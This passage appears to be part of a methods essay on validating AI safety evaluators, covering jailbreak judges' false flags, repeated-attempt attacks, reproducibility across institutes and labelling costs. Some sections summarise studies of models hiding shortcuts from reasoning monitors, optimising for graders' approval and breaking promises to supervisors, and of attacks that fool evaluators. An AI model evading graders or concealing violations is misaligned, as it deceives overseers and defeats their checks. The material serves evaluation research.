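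In Schwinn and colleagues' audit, unlike the PSA case, StrongREJECT chose the outputs and the researchers then tested other judges. If those judges' errors were independent of StrongREJECT's, the selection wouldn't have changed their error rates. The low accuracy therefore means either that the four judges share many of StrongREJECT's mistakes or that they are poor at judging attack outputs in general. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, so the paper's conclusion that judges in adversarial settings do "only slightly better than a random coin-flip" is too strong.

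The audit is still good evidence that flags from an attack need checking, and that another judge of the same kind is a poor way to check them. About 78% of StrongREJECT's flags were wrong. Even a judge that caught 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of harmless ones would have about the same share of wrong flags if 0.15% of outputs were harmful, which is plausible when an attack makes thousands of attempts.

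These errors can also change which attack looks best. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate until the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags that were right, which put it last. This correction is rough because it ignores harm the judge missed and treats a request with one flagged answer like a request with ten. If 22% of flags are right and errors are independent, the chance that at least one flag is right is 22% with one flagged answer, 70% with five and 91% with ten. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request. However, the judge probably makes similar errors on answers to the same request, so having a person read them is safer.

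A team can avoid the bias by also labelling a random sample of the outputs that the first judge passed, and weighting the results to match the full population. This works badly when misses are rare. If the team sampled 100 of the outputs that the invented evaluator passed, its estimate of the true positive rate would be 100% if it found no harmful outputs, 91% if it found one and 84% if it found two.

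The same people should label the flagged and unflagged samples, using the same procedure. If specialists check the flagged cases and less careful labellers check the rest, the study has what medical researchers call differential verification bias, and the error rates it reports may be lower than the true ones.

### Do newer judges cope better?

The audit's judges are old. HarmBench's classifier is a version of Llama 2, from 2023, and the other three date from 2024. None of the more recent studies repeats the audit with current judges, but some give partial evidence.

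*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge on 154 of the deliberately flawed answers from the earlier work on strategic dishonesty. These answers should count as failures when judged on whether they would work. Gemini 3 Flash classified 57.8% of them as successful attacks with a plain grading prompt, and 95.5% with StrongREJECT's instructions. Nobody checked each answer for errors, so a few may have been correct, but that would hardly explain such high figures.

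The gap between 57.8% and 95.5% comes from the instructions alone, because the underlying model was the same. A newer model therefore doesn't make an old grading method valid. Under StrongREJECT's instructions, the grader rates how specific and convincing an answer is, and a good fake meets both criteria.

People also still rely on agreement between judges. The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) tested 31 models and labelled their outputs by majority vote among gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Human reviewers saw only outputs that had no majority or were flagged as uncertain. Three yes/no verdicts always produce a majority, so without an uncertainty flag, no person would see a mistake that all three judges made. These judges are much stronger than those in the 2026 audit and may share fewer errors, but this needs to be measured. People could do so by labelling a random sample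 of the outputs on which all three judges agreed.

### Many attempts find the false positives

A low false positive rate offers little protection when an attack can try again and again. Attackers usually count a request as a success if the evaluator flags any of the answers. If each harmless answer independently has probability f of a wrong flag, the chance of at least one false success in K attempts is

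1 − (1 − f)^K

| Attempts per request | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% |

With a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attack that never works would appear to succeed on 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts each, and on practically all of them after 10,000. Keeping false successes below 5% of requests with 10,000 attempts each would require a false positive rate of about 0.0005%. To demonstrate that rate, a team would need to test the evaluator on nearly 600,000 labelled harmless outputs without a single false positive.

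Real attempts aren't independent, which can greatly change the false success rate. Suppose the 0.1% false positive rate comes entirely from 1% of requests, on which the evaluator wrongly flags one answer in ten. After 1,000 attempts per request, the false success rate is 1%, compared with 63% if attempts were independent. The ordinary false positive rate is 0.1% in both cases, so measuring it doesn't show which one applies. Nguyen and colleagues therefore advise validating the complete procedure, including how it selects answers and combines verdicts.

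More attempts also uncover real failures, which makes the results hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the 50 harmful requests without any attack. With one answer per request, neither the keyword filter nor Qwen3-30B counted any successes. With 100 answers per request, the filter counted all 50 requests as successes and Qwen3-30B counted half. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated. Llama 2 may well give a harmful answer occasionally, but an evaluator that judged all 100 answers and wrongly flagged 0.7% of answers would also count about half the requests as successes for a model that never complied.

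The practical solution is to have people read the answers that the evaluator flags as successes. If an attack stops at its first flagged answer, a 400-request benchmark produces at most 400 answers to read, however many attempts the attack made. When a person rejects an answer, the attack should resume from that point, because a later attempt may produce a real success.

Some attacks use a judge's scores to decide what to try next. Their attempts aren't a random sample of outputs, so error rates measured on ordinary outputs no longer apply. Accuracy on ordinary outputs isn't a good guide to resistance to attack either. In Eiras and colleagues' tests, WildGuard was the most accurate of four classifiers on unaltered replies, but it missed every harmful reply in two of the three tests that targeted the evaluator. The validation report should therefore give results under attack separately and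 name the attacks.

### Training against a grader

Training applies the same kind of pressure, often over far more attempts. A developer who rewards a model for passing a safety grader wants the model to stop causing harm, but training can also favour harm that the grader misses.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives of an agent that earns a reward for finishing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. In the simplest case, breaking a rule pays whenever

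gain from the violation > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose an agent gains 1 point from each violation and loses 10 if the grader catches it. If the grader catches 90% of violations, the agent loses 8 points per violation on average. But if the grader catches only 5% of one particular kind, the agent gains 0.5 points on average from each violation of that kind, and training will tend to reinforce it. An overall true positive rate of 90% doesn't show this, so a grader used for training needs a pass mark for each type of harm. Baum thinks better monitors help but don't remove the underlying incentive.

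Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example from a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant.

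Suppose there were 100 shortcuts at the start of training and, after the 26% rise, 126 at the end. A perfect reader of the reasoning would have found 89 at the start and 80 at the end, and someone relying on those counts might have concluded that training had reduced the problem. The reader's true positive rate would have dropped from 89% to 64% without any change in the reader, so a validation from the start of training would have been out of date by the end.

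Training can also make a model's scores less informative even when the grader makes no mistakes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the second copy's documents swapped these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

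The early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 24% when they described one that rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so its honesty depended much more on which grader the documents described.

To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please either the grader, users or the company's leaders, and on short Python tasks the method identified the right one each time. The o3 results come from a single training run, mostly on coding tasks, and safety training might have changed them. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some other difference between the sets of documents influenced the models.

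A model that optimises for the grader's approval behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. So even if an evaluator labels every test output correctly, a low harm rate may poorly predict how the model behaves when no grader is present. More reference labels wouldn't reveal this, because they would agree with the evaluator's verdicts. The stated range of valid use should specify that the harm rate describes behaviour under test conditions, and whether the model was trained against this grader or a similar one.

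### How laboratories deal with cheats

Anti-doping and forensic laboratories also test samples from people who want a particular result. They usually screen with a quick test and confirm suspicious results with a more specific one, often mass spectrometry. Laboratories that test urine for drugs may check whether someone has diluted it. Anti-doping authorities can store samples for up to ten years and retest them with better methods. Retesting has caught dozens of Olympic athletes long after their events.

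AI developers can easily keep the outputs behind each safety claim and regrade them when a better evaluator appears. For a safety team, regrading outputs that passed is more useful than rechecking those that were flagged, because it can catch cheating that the first evaluator missed, while rechecking flagged outputs only protects against false accusations.

Working with adversaries doesn't guarantee good validation. *Methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* reports that two of the three studies gave toxicology tests only to people who had failed the police assessment. This is the same verification bias as in the PSA example.

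The problem is also harder in AI than in sport, because an athlete may get a handful of test results a year, whereas a model in training can get a verdict on every attempt. Developers have three main ways to limit what a model learns from those verdicts.

**Sealed test sets.** An outside body can keep the test outputs and labels secret, so that nobody can tune an evaluator on them. Each reported score still reveals some information about the test set. Suppose a developer submits ten evaluators, each with a true positive rate of 85%, to a sealed set with 100 harmful outputs. If their errors are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one scores 90% or more. The protocol should limit submissions and require fresh items for the final test. The outside body can also keep secret the prompts given to a graded model, but this won't help much if the model has learned to produce outputs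 that graders in general score highly, since such a model can do well on prompts it has never seen.

Using separate graders for training and testing helps only if the graders make different mistakes. Suppose each grader catches 90 of 100 harmful outputs, and training removes all the harm that the training grader catches. The remaining harm is the kind that the training grader missed. If the test grader's errors are independent of the training grader's, it still catches 90% of that harm. If it shares 7 of the training grader's 10 misses, it catches only 30%. The team should therefore measure the test grader on harm that the training grader misses. At a 10% miss rate, collecting 100 such examples takes about 1,000 labelled harmful outputs. The team should also check that the graders are separate, because two graders with different names may well share a base model or training labels.

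A confirmatory method that works on a different principle from the original evaluator is harder to satisfy by accident. Wu and colleagues built SEAV, which splits an answer into steps, searches the web for evidence on each and checks whether their order makes sense. It counted 42.2% of the 154 deliberately flawed answers as successes, compared with 57.8% for the plain judge. Giving the plain judge web search had almost no effect (57.1%), so the step-by-step checking seems to account for most of the improvement. On three of four public benchmarks, SEAV also rejected between 22% and 51% of sampled answers that earlier evaluators had counted as successes.

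SEAV still provides only partial confirmation, because Gemini 3 Flash interprets the evidence and gives the final score. Running code or asking a specialist provides more independent confirmation. Wu and colleagues also present SEAV as a supplement to refusal tests.

Of the three, confirmation on a random sample seems the most valuable, provided the sample includes outputs the evaluator passed. Its fresh labels can measure how much validity the evaluator has already lost, whereas sealed sets and separate graders slow the loss.

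### When to validate again

A change in the flag rate is a poor trigger for revalidation. Developers hope that each new model will draw fewer flags, but an evaluator that has stopped recognising harm will also produce fewer flags. Only new labels can tell these apart, so revalidation should follow from what has changed:

| Change in the graded systems | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of a model already in the range | Error rates on a fresh labelled sample of its outputs |
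| New model family, language or format | Error rates, near misses and detection limit on the new material |
| New attack, or many more attempts | Human review of apparent successes and a sample of apparent failures |
| Training or model selection on the evaluator's verdicts | All tests on the new model's outputs, plus a confirmatory method |

Even the first row takes some work, because harmful outputs become harder to find as models improve. At a harm rate of 1%, collecting 100 harmful outputs from ordinary traffic means reading about 10,000 outputs. A developer could collect them faster from a version of the same model without safety training. Those outputs may differ in style from the released model's rare failures, so the team should add every failure it finds in the released model and report the two groups separately.

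## Would another organisation get the same result?

A validation report describes how an evaluator performed at the organisation that ran the study. Regulators, customers and other developers may want to run the same evaluator or compare their own figures with the published ones. Their staff, software and access to the underlying model will differ, and any of these can change the result.

### What laboratories do when a method moves

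Under ICH's guideline, a laboratory that receives a validated method can repeat some or all of the validation tests, compare its results with the sender's on the same samples, or do both. Alternatively, several laboratories can validate the method together, which is called co-validation, against criteria they set beforehand. Their pooled data can also replace a separate transfer study at each site.

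Two other practices involve more laboratories. In a collaborative trial, many laboratories apply one written method to the same samples, and the spread of their results is used to measure the method's precision. The international standard ISO 5725 covers these trials. In proficiency testing, an organiser sends out samples without revealing what is in them, and each laboratory analyses them with its routine method to test how well it performs. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17043, covers the organisers.

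ICH doesn't usually require a trial between laboratories for a drug application, but it recommends considering one when a method will become a standard or when several sites will use it. An evaluator that a developer publishes for general use seems to meet both conditions.

### How far apart can two results be?

Results from different organisations vary for two reasons. Each organisation's own results vary from run to run, and organisations also differ from each other in ways that persist however often they repeat the test. The variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

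reproducibility variance = between-organisation variance + within-organisation variance

Suppose many organisations measure the same model's harm rate, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between organisations and 2 points within each one. The overall standard deviation is √(5² + 2²) = √29, or about 5.4 points. The difference between two organisations' single results then has a standard deviation of √2 × 5.4, or about 7.6 points, so 95% of the time the two results would differ by no more than 1.96 × 7.6, or about 15 points.

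So if one organisation reports a harm rate of 20% for its model and another reports 8% for a different model, the two models could be equally safe. More runs would hardly help, because even with unlimited runs the smallest detectable difference would be about 14 points. If one organisation graded both models, its bias would mostly cancel, and the smallest detectable difference would fall to about 5.5 points. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping the criteria, rubrics and graders the same in any comparison, and this is a good reason to do so. But the bias cancels only if the evaluator is equally strict with both models.

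A standard deviation of 5 points can't apply to a model with a harm rate of 1%, so a trial has to use models with harm rates close to those that matter. It also needs enough organisations. With three, the true standard deviation of their results could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the observed one, and with eight the range narrows to about 0.7 to 2.0 times.

### Joint tests between institutes and companies

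AI has nothing quite like a collaborative trial of a harmfulness evaluator, but a few exercises come fairly close. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published results from testing each other's models. Each company used its own tests, so the exercise provides little evidence of whether their graders would give the same verdict on the same output.

Government institutes have compared their methods more directly. In a test by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, the American, British and Singaporean members gave one model the same set of school maths problems. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 94.8% and 96.4% in the other two. Marking a maths answer takes no judgement about harm, but the institutes' software extracted answers differently, and they set different limits on the length of the model's output. They found these differences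 by sharing code and logs. Singapore's updated score was 96.2%, and the standard deviation across the three institutes fell from 3.4 points to 0.9.

Later exercises used language-model judges. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared one judge with human annotators in ten languages. They disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in English. On one set of 400 Japanese answers, the judge flagged 41 of the 81 that people found unacceptable, a true positive rate of 51%, and none that people accepted. A Japanese institute that adopted this judge because of its English results would have reported about half the rate of unacceptable answers that human annotators found.

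Some of the variation between languages probably comes from the annotators, because each language had its own. In one case, a French and an English annotator saw similar answers about disabling copyright enforcement, but only the French annotator thought the answer gave usable instructions.

The next exercise tested AI agents that could use tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was much higher than in the chat exercise, perhaps mainly because agents' transcripts are harder to judge. But the Japanese annotators in the chat exercise could see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced them, while the agent exercise kept the verdicts separate from the main annotation sheet.

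Both judges were generally more lenient than people, but they were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. An organisation that corrected for the usual leniency would therefore have made its Mandarin results worse. Some annotators also used "not applicable" more readily than others, and the disagreement rate excluded tasks with that label.

### One judge in two systems

The closest thing to a collaborative trial is *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026), a study by the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes. The institutes gave three AI agents 12 ordinary tasks involving sensitive data, such as scheduling a meeting with another company without revealing plans to sue it. Both institutes used the same scenarios, agents, judge and scoring criteria, but each built its own software and tools. Every agent attempted every task ten times in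 each institute's system.

The table shows the percentage of runs that met every safety criterion and the percentage that met every correctness criterion:

| Scenarios and agent | Safe, Singapore's system | Safe, Korea's system | Correct, Singapore's system | Correct, Korea's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's scenarios, A | 51.7 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 41.7 |
| Singapore's scenarios, B | 100.0 | 98.3 | 58.3 | 35.0 |
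| Singapore's scenarios, C | 55.0 | 47.5 | 50.0 | 43.3 |
| Korea's scenarios, A | 46.4 | 40.0 | 71.4 | 70.0 |
| Korea's scenarios, B | 60.0 | 52.9 | 74.5 | 66.7 |
| Korea's scenarios, C | 36.5 | 38.0 | 65.4 | 50.0 |

Baek and colleagues take the differences as a sign of how hard it is to reproduce results with independently built systems. The safety figures are weak evidence for this because they differ by at most 7.5 points. With no more than 60 runs on each side, sampling error alone could produce a gap of up to about 18 points when the rate is near 50%, so the safety figures can't rule out a real difference of 10 points either. Of the 12 comparisons, only agent B's correctness on Singapore's scenarios (58.3% against 35.0%) shows a gap that looks too large for sampling error.

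The rule for unfinished runs also affects the result. On Korea's scenarios, agent C met 89.7% of the individual correctness criteria in Singapore's system and 74.2% in Korea's. But Singapore excluded 8 of agent C's 60 runs because they didn't finish within its limit, while Korea excluded none. If Singapore had counted every criterion in those 8 runs as unmet, its figure would have been 79.0%, and the gap would have shrunk from 15.5 points to 4.8.

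The judge seemed to do better on transcripts from Singapore's system than on those from Korea's. Human reviewers disagreed with 3 of its 408 verdicts for Singapore and 18 of 408 for Korea. Either the Korean transcripts were harder to judge or the reviewers applied the criteria differently. Having the same people review transcripts from both systems, without knowing which was which, would help distinguish these explanations.

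Many of the disagreements were about questions that the criteria didn't settle. In one task, an agent had to summarise software issues and remove sensitive data, but it read only their titles. The judge counted this as safe because the agent never saw the sensitive data. The human reviewer chose "not applicable" because the agent's ability to remove the data hadn't been tested. Both answers are reasonable, but two organisations that choose differently will report different safety rates for identical behaviour.

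### The same answers with another evaluator

Organisations that publish attack success rates often use different evaluators. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *When Scanners Lie*, using Garak, an open-source tool that runs many kinds of attack on a model and reports how often they succeed. They ran 25 kinds of attack on three models, then had two evaluators grade the same set of about 23,000 answers. One was Garak's own set of evaluators, most of which follow fixed rules such as searching for particular phrases. The other was Grok 4.1 with general instructions for recognising a successful attack.

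The two evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of answers for 22 of the 25 kinds of attack, and on more than half for six of them. For an attack called Misleading, they disagreed on 97%. Two evaluators that decided by coin toss would disagree only about half the time, so 97% looks more like the result of nearly opposite definitions of success than of random error.

These disagreement rates don't show how much the attack success rate changes from one evaluator to another. If two evaluators each flag 20 of the same 100 answers, with no overlap, they disagree on 40% of answers but report the same success rate. The paper's figure that scores can vary by up to 33 points in either direction is a worst case, because it assumes that all of an evaluator's disagreements with the reference labels go the same way.

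Those reference labels came from a third model, GPT-5.2. On the 22 unstable kinds of attack, Grok matched them 89% of the time and Garak's evaluators 72%. GPT-5.2 also worked from a general definition of success, which may have favoured Grok. The paper's first author labelled 200 answers and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them, which is reassuring, although a check by someone outside the team would have been stronger. Switching to a language model doesn't always help, since Garak's evaluators did better than Grok on 4 of the 22 kinds of attack.

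An attack success rate means little unless the report names the evaluator. Anyone who wants to compare rates from two organisations should have one evaluator regrade both sets of stored answers. This can be cheap. Grading everything with Grok added about $5 to the roughly $15 cost of a scan.

Stored answers would also make proficiency testing easy to run. An organiser could have specialists label a few hundred outputs, send them out without the labels, and ask each organisation for its usual evaluator's verdicts. Every participant would get exactly the same text, whereas chemical samples can vary from bottle to bottle or spoil in the post. As with sealed test sets, each round would need new outputs.

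### What has to travel with an evaluator

To transfer an evaluator, the sending organisation has to hand over everything that affects its verdicts:

| What to send | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, including the message around each output | A small change of wording shifts the harm rate |
| The exact model version, or the model itself | The receiver's version is stricter or more lenient |
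| Settings, including length limits | The grader runs out of space before it gives a verdict |
| The threshold | The same score leads to a different verdict |
| Parsing code, and rules for unreadable, unfinished and "not applicable" cases | The two organisations count different cases |
| The policy, with labelled outputs and the sender's verdicts on them | The receiver can't tell whether the transfer worked |

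The receiver then regrades the stored outputs and compares its verdicts with the sender's. Suppose it regrades 500, and the protocol requires the upper end of the 95% interval for the share of differing verdicts to be below 5%. If 10 verdicts differ, the interval reaches about 3.6% and the transfer passes. If 20 differ, the transfer fails because the interval reaches about 6%, even though the observed share is only 4%. As with control samples, the limit has to allow for the evaluator's ordinary noise. If the protocol required only that there be no statistically significant difference, a receiver could pass by regrading very few outputs.

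Matching verdicts show that the evaluator was transferred correctly, but not that it works on the receiver's own outputs. For example, the judge that missed half of the unacceptable Japanese answers could have passed a transfer test on English answers. The receiver therefore also needs to label some of its own outputs and check the evaluator's error rates on them.

### Closed models, dangerous data and private policies

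If an evaluator runs on a closed model, the provider can change or withdraw that model, and then nobody can repeat the original measurement. Even while the model is available, outsiders need to know which model was used. Seah et al. and Baek et al. identify their judges only by letters, so another institute couldn't repeat their grading exactly.

One answer is to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. This may reduce accuracy. In the agent exercise, the smaller, open-weight judge had the higher disagreement rates. A downloaded model also may not behave identically everywhere, since the 2024 pilot lists hardware and quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory) among the choices that can affect results. If only a closed model is good enough, the sender has to revalidate the evaluator on the stored labelled outputs whenever the model changes.

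A developer can't send other organisations a set of working weapons instructions just to test an evaluator, but a government institute with secure computers could hold the dangerous outputs, run each organisation's evaluator on them and report only the error rates. This is harder when an evaluator uses a closed model, because the institute would have to send the text to the model's provider or have the model installed on its own machines.

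For some harms, invented data works nearly as well as real data, though there is no easy substitute for a nerve agent recipe. The passwords and customer records in the Singaporean and Korean scenarios can be fake, because an AI agent that emails a fake password to the wrong person has made the same mistake as one that emails a real password.

**Private policies.** Companies may not want to publish their detailed rules on harmful content, since attackers could look for gaps in them. A company can show the rules to an outside tester under a confidentiality agreement, or let the tester submit outputs to the evaluator and receive verdicts without seeing its prompt. With the second arrangement, the tester can measure error rates against their own labels, but can't tell whether a disagreement means the evaluator made a mistake or the policy defines harm differently.

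A shared public policy would avoid this problem, at least for trials between organisations. It could consist of narrow factual questions. Baek and colleagues asked, for example, whether any email disclosed an API key (a password for software), rather than whether it disclosed anything sensitive. Their judge agreed with people on 96% to 99% of individual criteria. In Singapore's system, it agreed on every criterion in 92% of transcripts, compared with 59% to 85% of tasks in the earlier agent exercise. The tasks and judges also differed, so the narrower questions may explain only part of the improvement. Companies could still use their private policies for their own decisions and report results under the public one for comparison.

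## How much work would validation take, and what would it change?

Most of the work is labelling. Running an evaluator again takes very little work, but people have to read every output that doesn't already have an established correct verdict. The number of outputs they must read depends mainly on the pass mark and on how far the evaluator's true performance exceeds it.

### How many harmful samples?

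Suppose a protocol requires a true positive rate of at least 95%, shown with 95% confidence. An evaluator whose true rate is exactly 95% would catch n independent samples in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ. The team wants that probability to be at most 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The evaluator must therefore catch 59 of 59. The same calculation gives 299 of 299 for a pass mark of 99%, and 2,995 of 2,995 for 99.9%. It also works for false positives, using harmless samples.

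A test that allows no misses is short, but it fails many good evaluators. One that truly catches 99% of harm has only a 55% chance of catching 59 samples in a row. Allowing some misses makes the test fairer and longer:

| Misses allowed | Samples to show 95% | Samples to show 99% | Samples to show 99.9% | Chance that a 99% evaluator passes the 95% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 | 55% |
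| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,740 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,290 | 87% |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | about 10,510 | 98% |

An evaluator that barely clears the pass mark needs far more samples. If its true rate is 97%, the team needs about 600 samples, with up to 21 misses allowed, for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is at least 95%. The invented evaluator from the worked example, whose true rate is 90%, has about the same chance of showing at least 85% if the team uses 300 samples and allows up to 34 misses.

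Samples that resemble each other provide less information than independent ones. If a team collects m answers to each request, and the evaluator's errors on answers to the same request have a correlation of ρ, the sample needs to be roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large. With ten answers per request and a correlation of 0.5, a requirement of 59 samples grows 5.5-fold, to about 325.

Separate tests for each language or type of harm multiply the number of samples again. Two languages and six types of harm make 12 groups, or 708 samples at 59 each. If passing required catching every sample, an evaluator with a true catch rate of 99% would pass less than once in 1,000 tries, and even one with a rate of 99.9% would fail about half the time. It makes more sense to require 95% overall and a lower rate, such as 80%, in each group. An evaluator tested on the same 708 samples could then miss up to 25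 in total and up to 6 in any one group. The overall figure is only meaningful if the mix of groups resembles the evaluator's real work.

### What people and graders cost

Prices for this kind of work are hard to find, but *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), gives some. The study compared language-model graders with a few people who weren't experts. Three administrative assistants each graded 47 school essays in about five hours, and three research assistants with little training in biology each graded 48 biology answers in about four. At $60 an hour, that is $6.38 per essay and $5 per biology answer. GPT-4.1 graded the same number of essays for 19 cents and the same number of biology answers for 16 cents, taking under 20 seconds for each set. It was about 1,500 times cheaper than the assistants, and would still be about 400 times cheaper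 than crowd workers paid about $16 an hour.

The grader was also at least as accurate as these people. The study measured error as the average distance from the experts' score, as a share of the scale. On essays, GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than the non-experts' 16%. On biology, after adjusting for individual graders, it was 1.5 points lower than their 14%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 5 points and significant. With three people per subject, neither result is strong evidence about non-experts in general, and Dev and colleagues call the pilot small and preliminary.

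No non-experts graded harmful answers, so the study doesn't show that a grader can replace people there. It did test graders on 596 answers from HarmBench that people had already scored. With the benchmark's own instructions, GPT-4.1's error was 9.8%, compared with 34.6% for Prometheus, an older model trained for grading. More elaborate methods made GPT-4.1 worse:

| Instructions for GPT-4.1 | Error on HarmBench |
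|---|---|
| Original rubric in one prompt | 9.8% |
| Rubric split into weighted criteria | 23.5% |
| Rubric rewritten by a language model | 43.6% |
| Prompt tuned automatically on synthetic examples | 46.9% |

The last three were attempts to improve the grader, and only the human scores showed that they had failed. But the error measure counts missed harm and false alarms alike, so even 9.8% doesn't give a true positive rate.

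Dev and colleagues note that their cost comparison assumes expert scores already exist. For a new evaluator they usually don't, and paying for them is most of the cost of validation.

### The price of one programme

Suppose a team validates an evaluator in one language and for one policy. It attacks a model to draw out harmful answers, and a quarter of the answers it collects turn out to be harmful. Three people label every output, at 5 minutes per label:

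| Material | Outputs | Hours | Cost at $60 an hour | Cost at $16 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers drawn out by attacks (300 harmful, 900 harmless) | 1,200 | 300 | $18,000 | $4,800 |
| Near misses, 100 each of five kinds | 500 | 125 | $7,500 | $2,000 |
| Outputs at five levels of severity | 300 | 75 | $4,500 | $1,200 |
| Total | 2,000 | 500 | $30,000 | $8,000 |

Validation would take three people about four weeks of full-time work. Grading all 2,000 outputs 15 times, to test repeatability and a dozen prompt wordings, would add little more than $100 at GPT-4.1's prices, so cost is not a good reason to skip those tests.

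Having specialists check 200 of the outputs would add $10,000, assuming they spend 15 minutes on each and charge $200 an hour. Collecting the 300 harmful outputs from ordinary traffic with a 1% harm rate would cost about $150,000, because reviewers would have to read 30,000 outputs once each at $60 an hour.

For comparison, Weidinger and colleagues report that one run of HELM, a large public benchmark, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models alone. A large developer can afford a validation study, but a university group might need to share one.

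### Deriving a pass mark from the decision

Take a release decision in which people check every flag, so that false positives drop out. Then

confirmed harm rate = true harm rate × true positive rate

If the developer can tolerate a true harm rate of 1% and plans to release the model when the confirmed rate is 0.95% or less, the evaluator has to catch at least 95% of harm. An evaluator that catches 70% could also be used, but the developer would have to lower its release limit to 0.7%. Both limits need a margin for sampling error.

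A research comparison needs less validation. If researchers only want to claim differences as large as that between harm rates of 20% and 30%, a true positive rate of 70% on each model is enough, provided that false positives are rare and equally common on both. In the worst case, the evaluator catches every harmful sample from the safer model and misses many from the other, but the ranking is still correct as long as 30% × true positive rate is more than 20%. Catching 9 of 9 harmful samples from each model would show that the evaluator meets the 70% threshold.

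A live filter also needs a limit on false positives. If a company has a million harmless conversations a day and can accept wrongly blocking 1,000, the false positive rate must be at most 0.1%. Showing this takes 2,995 harmless samples with none flagged. The invented evaluator would block 50,000 of them a day.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulation should require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, with third-party experts reviewing the justifications. The assumptions they list include that developers have considered every relevant threat and that testers have drawn out a model's full abilities. A grader's error rates would fit on this list, and they are easier to check than most of the other items. But Barnett and Thiergart think several of the other assumptions can't currently be justified, and a perfect grader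 wouldn't change that.

### What would change in practice?

Validation would often make published attack success rates lower and less precise. Suppose an evaluator counts an attack as successful on 120 of 400 requests, or 30%. People read those 120 answers and confirm 66 successes, or 16.5% of all requests. If the evaluator catches 90% of real successes, the corrected rate is about 18%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 23%, not counting uncertainty in the 90% figure. Another attack with a published rate of 26% might well be better than this one.

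Researchers would also have to stop ranking models whose scores are close. Suppose two models each produce 1,000 outputs, the evaluator flags about 13.5% of them, and the team has measured the evaluator's error rates on 300 harmful and 900 harmless outputs from each model. Sampling error alone could produce a gap of about 3 points between the two flag rates. The possibility that the evaluator treats the two models differently raises that to about 3.5 points. A leaderboard would therefore have to list models 1 point apart as tied.

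Validation would narrow the uses of some evaluators. The judge that missed half of the unacceptable Japanese answers would fall below almost any sensible pass mark in Japanese, but could still be used for English. The HarmBench classifier, which missed 36% of harm in stories, would be a poor choice for a product that writes fiction.

Release thresholds would probably change the most. A promise that a model causes harm less than once in 10,000 outputs means little if the developer's evaluator can't distinguish that rate from once in 100. The developer would have to pay for enough human review to support the promise, or make a weaker one.

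### Did formal validation help forensic science?

Forensic science offers a partial precedent. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed whether published studies supported several ways of matching evidence to a suspect. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (Quigley-McBride and Blackall, 2025) recounts that only two kinds of DNA analysis and fingerprint comparison passed, with the finding on fingerprints based on two studies.

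Matching bullets and cartridge cases to guns did not pass PCAST's review. According to *Surveying practicing firearm examiners*, PCAST found one suitable study, still unpublished, in which examiners wrongly declared a match in about 1 in 66 comparisons. The rate could plausibly have been as high as 1 in 46, and more than a third of the verdicts were inconclusive.

Guyll, Madon and colleagues later produced better evidence on firearms in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (2023). They found uniformly low error rates, but other performance measures depended on the gun model and on how they counted inconclusive verdicts. Those verdicts were common and suggested that the cartridges came from different guns, which would favour a defendant. Leaving them out would have hidden this evidence, much as dropping a grader's unreadable verdicts can hide harm.

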